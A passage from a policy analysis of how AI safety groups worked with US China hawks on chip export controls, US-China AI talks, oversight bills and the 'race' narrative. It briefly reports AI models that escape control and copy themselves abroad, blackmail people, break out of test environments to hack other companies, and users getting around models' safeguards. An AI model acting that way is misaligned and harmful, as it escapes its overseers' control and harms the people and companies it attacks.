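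The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the English version of the Chinese statement still called it AI. More seriously, the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The published terms would not oblige Washington to notify Beijing if, for example, an American model escaped its developer's control and began copying itself onto servers abroad.

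The administration also set limits on where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

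The most substantial promise became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise could mean very little, because a general who approves a list of 500 targets chosen by an AI system would satisfy it.

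### Asking for cooperation without the China argument

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had asked for much more. On April 29, two weeks before the Beijing summit, he hosted a panel at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; Xue Lan of Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, the scientists thought it would be suicidal to race China to build superintelligence. Tegmark had already made this argument against the "entente".

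In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued on May 11, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines", to ensure that models were safe, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. He pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

The attacks began before the panel met. Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Within about two weeks, Bessent was himself promoting AI talks with the Chinese government. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table", Fox News reported. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said he respected Sanders' concerns but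 thought them overstated, and he objected to discussing them with the Chinese Communist Party. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders' idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy", according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China.

In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders gave the reasonable answer that if Trump could meet with Xi, American scientists could meet with Chinese ones.

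Some of the hostility came from Sanders's proposal in March for an immediate federal ban on building new AI data centers, which would have slowed American companies whatever China did. Mark Warner, the Democrat who cosponsored the bill to reward informants on chip smuggling, called the ban "idiocy" that would help China. So the reaction to the panel does not show how Washington would have treated a less controversial senator hosting the same guests.

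Several organizations also argued for international limits without promising that America would win. PauseAI campaigns for a treaty to pause training of the most powerful systems, and ControlAI for a ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about uncontrollable AI for two decades, tried to answer the claim that Beijing would never cooperate. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern, including an expert's warning about human extinction. These statements show that people in China can discuss the danger in public, but do not commit the Chinese government to anything.

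This argument had some appeal on the right too. Steve Bannon had called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to get an international agreement from Xi and end the "reckless competition".

### What each approach obtained

By late November, ARI's requests had fared better than Sanders':

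| Request in May 2026 | Who made it | Reported result by late November |
|---|---|---|
| A direct line for AI incidents | ARI | Both governments announced one, without defining an incident |
| Human responsibility for offensive operations that use AI | ARI | An agreement on major military operations, according to Bessent's television interview |
| Limits on AI cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure | ARI | None |
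| "AI redlines" drawn up by scientists | Sanders | None |
| Progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence | Sanders | None |

The match is not evidence that ARI influenced the talks. Sanders had noticed AI safety on the summit's agenda by April 29, before ARI's polling began, and Bessent had announced that the talks would focus on nonstate actors before ARI welcomed the talks. ARI mostly asked for things the administration might have wanted anyway, while Sanders asked for a treaty it was never likely to sign. No public document shows that ARI, Sanders or any of the campaign groups shaped what the American side proposed.

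ARI had better access to the offices writing chip bills, but that access did not visibly help the case for cooperation with China. Dave McCormick, the Pennsylvania Republican, had cosponsored the GAIN AI Act and backed the language on overseas data centers in the 2026 defense package. In a Fox interview, he called Sanders' panel "crazy", citing Chinese espionage and an existential fight for AI leadership. He was attacking Sanders, not ARI or Trump's talks, so he might have been more receptive to a quieter proposal. But he wanted to keep Chinese scientists out of the Capitol for the same reasons he supported chip controls.

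Sanders' approach put the case for a treaty plainly before Congress, though its audience was mostly staffers and progressive activists. It was also easy for opponents to attack. The Future of Life Institute's founder could at least tell that audience that nobody wins a race to uncontrollable AI, an argument that ARI's poll question would have made difficult.

### Whether chips were on the table

A government can keep its chip controls separate from talks, or it can use them as leverage in the talks. The Cold War is a good precedent for keeping them separate. Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties while Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. A Chinese expert quoted by China Daily, a state newspaper, similarly said that the superpowers had reduced nuclear risks while competing fiercely. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual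 Distrust*, also wanted practical cooperation alongside competition.

The precedent is weaker for a treaty that limits AI itself because, as Ales Ziegler noted, Moscow negotiated as a rough equal of the United States, and chip controls are meant to keep China from becoming one.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose protecting the talks by limiting them to exchanges between experts and leaving out export controls. That is sensible if the aim is to share methods for stopping cyberattacks. But it gives up the argument that the controls provide leverage, because Washington cannot bargain with them in talks that exclude them.

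There is some evidence that chips came up at the summits, but none that Trump and Xi traded them for promises about AI safety. Trump said the two had discussed both Nvidia's H200 chip and guardrails in Beijing. The administration granted licenses to sell the chip to China that month, but Trump had announced the sales five months before the summit, so the licenses may have had nothing to do with it. In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer charged that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls". The White House denied it and claimed to have the strictest controls in modern history, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

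If the H200 was an offer, it was an unattractive one. Sales of the chip to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China built up its own chip industry. He also said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better. That sounds like a refusal to trade, though Bessent did not say that Xi had asked for a better chip.

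Beijing may have cared more about preventing new controls than removing old ones. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China was trying to extend the trade truce and prevent further American restrictions. The Heritage Foundation (2026) observed that the administration announced no new restrictions in Beijing. If CSIS is right, Washington could have bargained with a promise not to tighten controls. Chip bills in Congress could have increased that leverage, since Trump could have offered to oppose them, but this would have meant using the safety groups' legislation as a threat and then dropping it.

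BIS tightened controls on the day Trump left for Asia in November by issuing its rule on overseas data centers (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said such practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The statement suggests that Beijing believed, or wanted others to believe, that the leaders' understanding covered technology restrictions, though the published terms on AI do not cover them.

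Yet the rule did not spoil the summit. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, an honor he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Two days after the ministry's threat, the leaders were discussing guardrails. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that any new control ruins every conversation about AI.

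It is much weaker evidence about a serious agreement. Governments can set up an incident channel with almost no sacrifice and without trusting each other. A limit on training powerful AI would require inspections and might stop one side from catching up. The chip controls could make such a limit harder to negotiate, particularly if Beijing saw it as another way to keep China behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) already expected more American restrictions and thought these would push China toward self-sufficiency.

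ARI's statement welcoming the talks did not mention chips or say what China would have to do to get any of the controls lifted.

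## Whether the alliance brought oversight of American AI companies

A safety group that helps a China hawk with a chip bill might gain an ally who later votes to regulate American AI companies. If this happened between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers who led the chip bills would have sponsored bills on testing, audits or incident reports, or voted against preemption when the vote was close. A few might also have said that a safety group had changed their minds.

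Timing also matters in judging whether the alliance changed a lawmaker's position. A senator who wanted to license AI developers before anyone lobbied him on chips did not need persuading. If a lawmaker takes up AI testing a week after an AI model hacks a company, the hack is more likely than the lobbying to be the reason.

### Six Republicans

| Republican | Chip sales to China | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Federal rules for American developers |
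|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks | Led the GAIN AI Act and the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act | Voted to remove it | Unclear |
| Tom Cotton | Led the Chip Security Act | Voted to remove it | Public First Action promotes him as a supporter of guardrails |
| Josh Hawley | Proposed cutting off AI trade with China | Voted to remove it | Wants a federal program to evaluate AI systems |
| Ted Cruz | Warned against "draconian restrictions" | Wrote the Senate version, then voted to remove it | Proposed letting companies seek waivers from federal rules |
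| John Moolenaar | Led the House version of the GAIN AI Act | Voted for a budget bill that included it | Unclear |
| Brian Mast | Led the House's AI OVERWATCH Act | Voted for a budget bill that included it | Unclear |

A lawmaker whose position is "unclear" may support or oppose audits. The chip bills that Banks, Moolenaar and Mast led would not require AI developers to test anything, so a lawmaker could support all of them and hold either position. Mast listed ARI among the supporters of his bill, but he was crediting its help on chips.

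Hawley, a Missouri Republican, comes closest to what the goodwill theory predicts. He is a China hawk, and he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would require the federal government to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But Hawley held both positions before the chip campaign began. In September 2023 he and Blumenthal published a plan that called for licensing developers of advanced AI and for export controls on China. ARI was founded later that year.

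A better case for the theory is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who questioned Jack Clark and Mark Beall at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. He has since sponsored two oversight bills, one of them with the AI Policy Network's support. Moran led none of the main chip bills, though, so he was hardly repaying safety groups for their help on chips. If the hearing influenced him, it was because witnesses told him about models that blackmail people and build their own successors. The chance to testify before the China committee was a benefit of working with hawks, but a different one from goodwill earned on chips.

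### The bans on state AI laws

Hawks could have helped safety groups most by opposing federal preemption of state AI laws, because the states had gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal ban on such laws in mid-2025 could have stopped them before they took effect, and no comparable federal bill was close to passing at the time.

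In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take a ban on state AI laws out of Trump's budget bill. Banks and Cotton voted to remove it, but so did senators who had never shown any interest in chips, and so did Cruz, who had written the Senate's version and gave up on it after a compromise collapsed. Because nearly every senator voted the same way, the vote does not show that hawks were friendlier to oversight than anyone else.

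The House vote is no more useful as evidence. Moolenaar and Mast, like almost every House Republican, voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year ban. But the ban took up about two pages of a bill more than 1,000 pages long that was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

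Republican leaders revived the ban that November and looked for a way to attach it to the defense bill. Safety groups were then trying to keep the GAIN AI Act in the bill and the ban out of it. Negotiators included neither, and because they decided this in private, no senator had to choose on the record.

The Republicans who did speak up rarely talked about China. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) found that they worried about lost jobs, chatbots and lonely men, and the rights of states. Greene wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. The industry, on the other side, cited China in its case for national rules.

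On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. Hawks in Congress didn't have to vote on the order, so any who disliked it could keep quiet.

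White House officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

In 2026, lawmakers in both chambers considered preempting state AI laws in exchange for federal oversight of AI companies. In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had rejected licensing for advanced AI two years earlier, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in return barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan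 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a similar exchange. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

On September 16, ARI and 19 other organizations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

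This letter offers the closest comparison with the chip campaign. Of the organizations whose people had signed June's letter on export controls, only ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI signed this one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Hudson Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation did not. The new signatories were mostly consumer, democracy and technology groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, but they also included the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

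ARI may not have asked the June signers to join, and a defense think tank that doesn't oppose audits might still decline to sign a letter about them. But if the chip campaign had built a coalition for oversight, at least one of its defense groups should have signed. The September signers also made a different argument. They did not mention China, and they warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity", which ARI and its allies had left out of their letters on chips.

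### The White House and model testing

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. A little over a year later, his officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the change to Mythos.

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies and wanted to expand access to 120, but the White House opposed the expansion on security grounds. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, early access to their models.

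Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). In October the framework was still secret, and Democrats were pressing the White House for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Outsiders therefore could not judge how thorough the assessments were.

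The Commerce Department took a much more coercive step in June, according to Mills, who writes for a small AI news site. It told Anthropic that the company needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. The license requirement resembles what the ENFORCE Act's sponsors wanted in 2024, when ARI backed their bill, and it shows that export law can restrain an American developer as well as a Chinese buyer.

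The department's decision is the best evidence that the safety groups' early bet on export controls was sound. But the department acted without the ENFORCE Act, and Mills does not connect any safety group or China hawk to the decision.

### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

In June, Obernolte won the House science committee's approval for a bill that would write the federal testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On July 23 he introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its cosponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with heavier duties for larger developers. The act would also set uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer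 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act was still only an outline in late November. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, released it on November 19 with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine violators, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. It would also let states adopt stricter rules. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline is much closer to what ARI had asked for in September.

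None of these six lawmakers led the main chip bills. Obernolte is the most interesting because he proposed compulsory audits two years after rejecting licenses. He still said his bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", so a lawmaker can promise American leadership while proposing to regulate American companies. But he seems to have reached that position independently of the chip coalition.

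Anthropic argued harder for chip controls than any other AI company, but it wanted less oversight for itself. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

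### Humans First and the Republican campaign

Some safety advocates also approached the right without using the China argument. Humans First grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought Trump supporters and left-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it began calling itself a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021.

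On May 18, more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Two weeks later, Trump chose voluntary assessments instead. The signers had openly asked for government approval of American models, which ARI and its hawkish allies had not done in their letters on chips.

Critics on the right called the group a front for effective altruists. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of a real movement. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported both sides. The group's origins support part of the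 charge but do not show that Kremer or Bannon was insincere. Kremer's own explanation was that stories about chatbots manipulating children had alarmed her.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, estimated that the wider effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years on politics, grantmaking and lobbying, and accused it of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Someone at the group had signed the September 2024 letter on export controls alongside ARI, but that cooperation had not earned the movement much goodwill.

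Public First Action tried rewarding Republicans directly. In July 2026 the group, which ARI's Brad Carson co-founded and Anthropic helps fund, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project began with more than $7 million in advertising featuring Hawley, Cotton, Florida senator Ashley Moody and Florida congressman Byron Donalds (Washington Examiner, *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*).

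Cotton is the clearest link between the two campaigns. His best-known AI bill would track chips abroad and place no requirements on American labs, but an advertising campaign for guardrails featured him. The money might encourage him to back audits one day. The campaign shows that the group wanted to be his ally, but it does not by itself show that he had adopted the group's views on oversight.

### Alarm, votes and children

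The sponsors of the oversight bills gave other reasons for acting. Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about swarms of rogue AI agents. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

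The timing fits this explanation too. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The heads of several large AI companies then called for slower development, and technology stocks fell. The Reuters story *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) described these events alongside the Senate talks on a duty of care. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after employees at Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. By then, the chip campaign had run for two years without a comparable burst of activity on oversight.

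Alarm about frontier models cannot fully explain the push for oversight. Republicans were fighting over state AI laws in 2025, before Mythos, and Kremer talked about children and suicide, not cyberattacks. Public opinion of AI had also been poor for some time. An Edelman survey that Weigel cited in November 2025 found that 32 percent of Americans felt confident about AI and 17 percent wanted more of it in everyday life. A year later, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the industry's political groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

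The backlash did not persuade those who controlled the agenda. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and, after a White House event with AI executives, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

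Safety groups may have helped in ways that leave little public trace. When a scandal makes Congress suddenly want a bill, lawmakers need someone to supply the details, and a group that already knows a senator's staff from a chip bill can quickly send them a draft on audits. But ARI and the AI Policy Network also lobbied for oversight directly, and they would probably have had most of the same meetings without working on chips.

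### Leicht's warning

Anton Leicht criticized the movement's choice of allies in *The Devil You Know*, well before most of this happened. He observed that there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, could therefore attack safety advocates without offending any powerful Republican. He could not have dismissed worries about jobs or children as easily.

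Leicht knew that some advocates had hopes for Hawley's bill with Blumenthal and for the House China committee, whose members had shown real interest in AGI. He thought they were mistaking publicity for lawmaking. A member of Congress can safely propose a strict bill that has no chance of passing, but might act differently with the power to govern. He also warned against empowering populists because of views they happened to hold at the time. He argued that advocates would do better to make a deal with the "tech right", meaning Sacks and the other technology figures around Trump, and accept federal preemption in exchange for safety rules on the most advanced models.

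His doubts about the bill look sound so far, since Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in September 2026. His deal also resembles the one Obernolte and Trahan drafted. He was less convincing about what would happen if the tech right lost influence. He feared that populists who knew little about the technology would take over, but Sacks had left his post by May 2026, and the White House turned to voluntary testing by technical staff. That policy was hardly populist, though the White House adopted it more because of Mythos than because of anyone's choice of allies.

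Leicht's general point is harder to dismiss. The chip bills that the hawks supported cost American AI companies very little, and some of the companies wanted them. An audit requirement would cost the companies money directly. Democrats did very well in the November midterms, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional scrutiny of AI companies in 2027. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of compulsory audits will have to ask Republican hawks like Banks to vote for a requirement that might slow American companies down.

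## Whether the alliance strengthened the idea of a race

Critics such as Richard Ngo worried that safety groups would encourage the race they feared. That charge combines three claims: that the groups repeated the race narrative, that this made other people believe it more firmly, and that the stronger belief damaged oversight of AI companies or cooperation with China.

The groups repeated the idea of a race. An ARI vice president signed the September 2024 letter about "global supremacy in AI", and ARI's executive director signed the June 2026 letter warning that the race could become "far harder to win". Some advocates were more careful. Mark Beall, for example, told Congress that there were two races, one that America should win and another in which all of humanity was racing against time. Whether this changed minds depends partly on how many people were already talking about a race.

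### Who was already telling the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the race narrative. Liu drew on that research for an article in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they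 argued for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

Institutions linked to AI safety are part of this history too. Liu includes CSET and RAND in a cluster that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded both. She also says Dario Amodei of Anthropic was key to spreading the idea that the first country to build AGI could gain lasting dominance. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so Liu and Hashim had a reason to leave out its role, which makes this part of their account easier to believe. But funding a think tank does not mean asking it to promote a race, and Open Philanthropy had warned about arms races when it created CSET.

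Liu's article doesn't mention any of the five groups that lobbied or polled in Washington. ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and CAIP all started in 2023, six years after the Chinese plan, when senators were already worried about China. In May 2023, at the first of a series of Senate hearings on AI, the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) treats the remark as part of a wider "AI nationalism" at the hearings. Coons cosponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but ARI shouldn't be credited with giving him the idea of a contest with China.

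### A ready-made argument against safety rules

The race narrative is useful to companies that want government support, and AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a "critical asset" for American AI firms. It is also useful to companies that want to avoid regulation. Liu describes four examples:

| Campaign | Who paid or led | How it used China |
|---|---|---|
| A website against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to require safety tests before release | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
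| OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data |
| The American Edge Project's television and Facebook advertisements, 2025 | Meta | America must protect its "competitive edge"; the project's chief executive said uncoordinated state laws would let China "surge ahead" |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" |

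Politicians made the same case. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Lawfare quotes him alongside the leader of a technology trade group, who cited the race to defend the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. David Sacks said the model's success showed that Trump had been right, because the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same.

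The China argument has a mixed record. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but opponents had other objections too, so the veto doesn't show that fear of China defeated the bill. California later passed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws almost unanimously, even though its supporters had invoked China.

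These campaigns did not get the idea that America was in a race from safety groups. But a safety group that had also called it a race would find it harder to respond by denying that there was one, and would have to argue that America could regulate AI and still win.

### What safety rules would cost in a race

Scott Alexander made that argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted the race as given and estimated that America had ten times as much AI compute as China, which gave it a lead of one or two years. He then asked how much of that lead safety rules would use up.

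The rules he had in mind were SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. They would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did such tests on budgets that Alexander guessed at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. A leading model might soon cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise that to about 1 percent. He thought later demands, such as outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

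Chip exports would matter far more than safety rules. Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed large legal sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to 1.7. Safety rules would have to make training almost six times as expensive to reduce a tenfold lead that far. Alexander therefore thought that Sacks, who opposed safety rules in the name of the race while supporting chip sales, had his priorities backward.

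The drop from about 30-fold to 1.7-fold somewhat overstates the effect of legal sales, because it also includes the effect of smuggling. The fairer comparison is from 10-fold to 1.7-fold, which is still a very large drop. The 1.7-fold figure also assumes that China would buy the chips. Washington approved sales of the H200, but Chinese companies had ordered few by November 2026. The compute lead had not collapsed as Alexander feared, though a future administration could offer better chips.

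Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points, and thought chip embargoes were probably good even though they helped Huawei. But he didn't believe the cost of compliance could be separated so neatly from the rest of a company's work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, worked in its legal department, and he thought they slowed the business by much more than that. He added that rules tend to accumulate, as they did for banks after 2008. Alexander's argument also relied on China's leaders not believing in superintelligence. Krishnan called this an "unstable parameter" because the Communist Party can redirect capital quickly when it sees an opportunity.

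Krishnan is right that delay can reduce a lead as well as add expense. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one or two years, a three-month review before release would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, even if the review cost only 1 percent of the training budget. But the laws Alexander was discussing did not require such a wait, and companies can do some testing while they finish a model. Krishnan also gave no measurement of how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down.

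Alexander had considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. If each added 10 percent and the increases compounded, training would cost 2.6 times as much and the lead would fall to a little under fourfold. That would be a serious loss, but smaller than the loss from large chip sales.

Alexander has the better argument about what the safety rules then under discussion would cost. But his essay could leave a reader less worried about testing and more committed to the race. It gives hawks a good reason not to fear modest safety rules, but he also writes that people in AI safety "actually want to win the race with China" because they understand what superintelligence could do in the hands of dictators.

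### What deregulation is supposed to buy

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He asks whether the sacrifice would make a country safer, but not whether the race is real. He finds that the answer depends on three premises: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down significantly, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

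Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index against the first premise. On a site where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Users' preferences are a poor measure of how well models do difficult work, so the true gap may have been larger. But Chinese developers caught up quickly with far less compute, helped by published research, open models and cheaper training.

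His evidence on the second premise is less convincing because much of it comes from other industries. In Britain, for example, financial companies that tried out products under a regulator's supervision won approval 40 percent faster than usual. This suggests that a well-run regulator can help companies, but it doesn't suggest that a safety audit would speed up a frontier model. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

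On the third premise, he argues that racing without safeguards would spread the ability to run cyberattacks and build biological weapons, and eventually produce AGI that nobody could control. Rivals would get many of the same capabilities within months, while the dangers would remain.

Short leads are a problem for safety groups as well as for deregulators. The main safety argument for holding China back was that a lead would allow time to make AI safe, but a lead that disappears in a year or so allows little. Supporters of chip controls can answer that the controls are meant to make the lead last longer. Abiri doubts that they do, because DeepSeek built its best-known early models with chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits. But DeepSeek's success with weaker chips does not show how much better it would have done with the best ones.

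Abiri's title refers to what happens when each government uses the other as an excuse. He finds a milder version of this in Beijing, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI. The final rules still required security assessments, and Baidu had to hold back Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed one. Sacks was therefore wrong to imply that China would leave its companies alone. But the rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", so part of the burden has little to do with catastrophic risk.

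### Is China racing?

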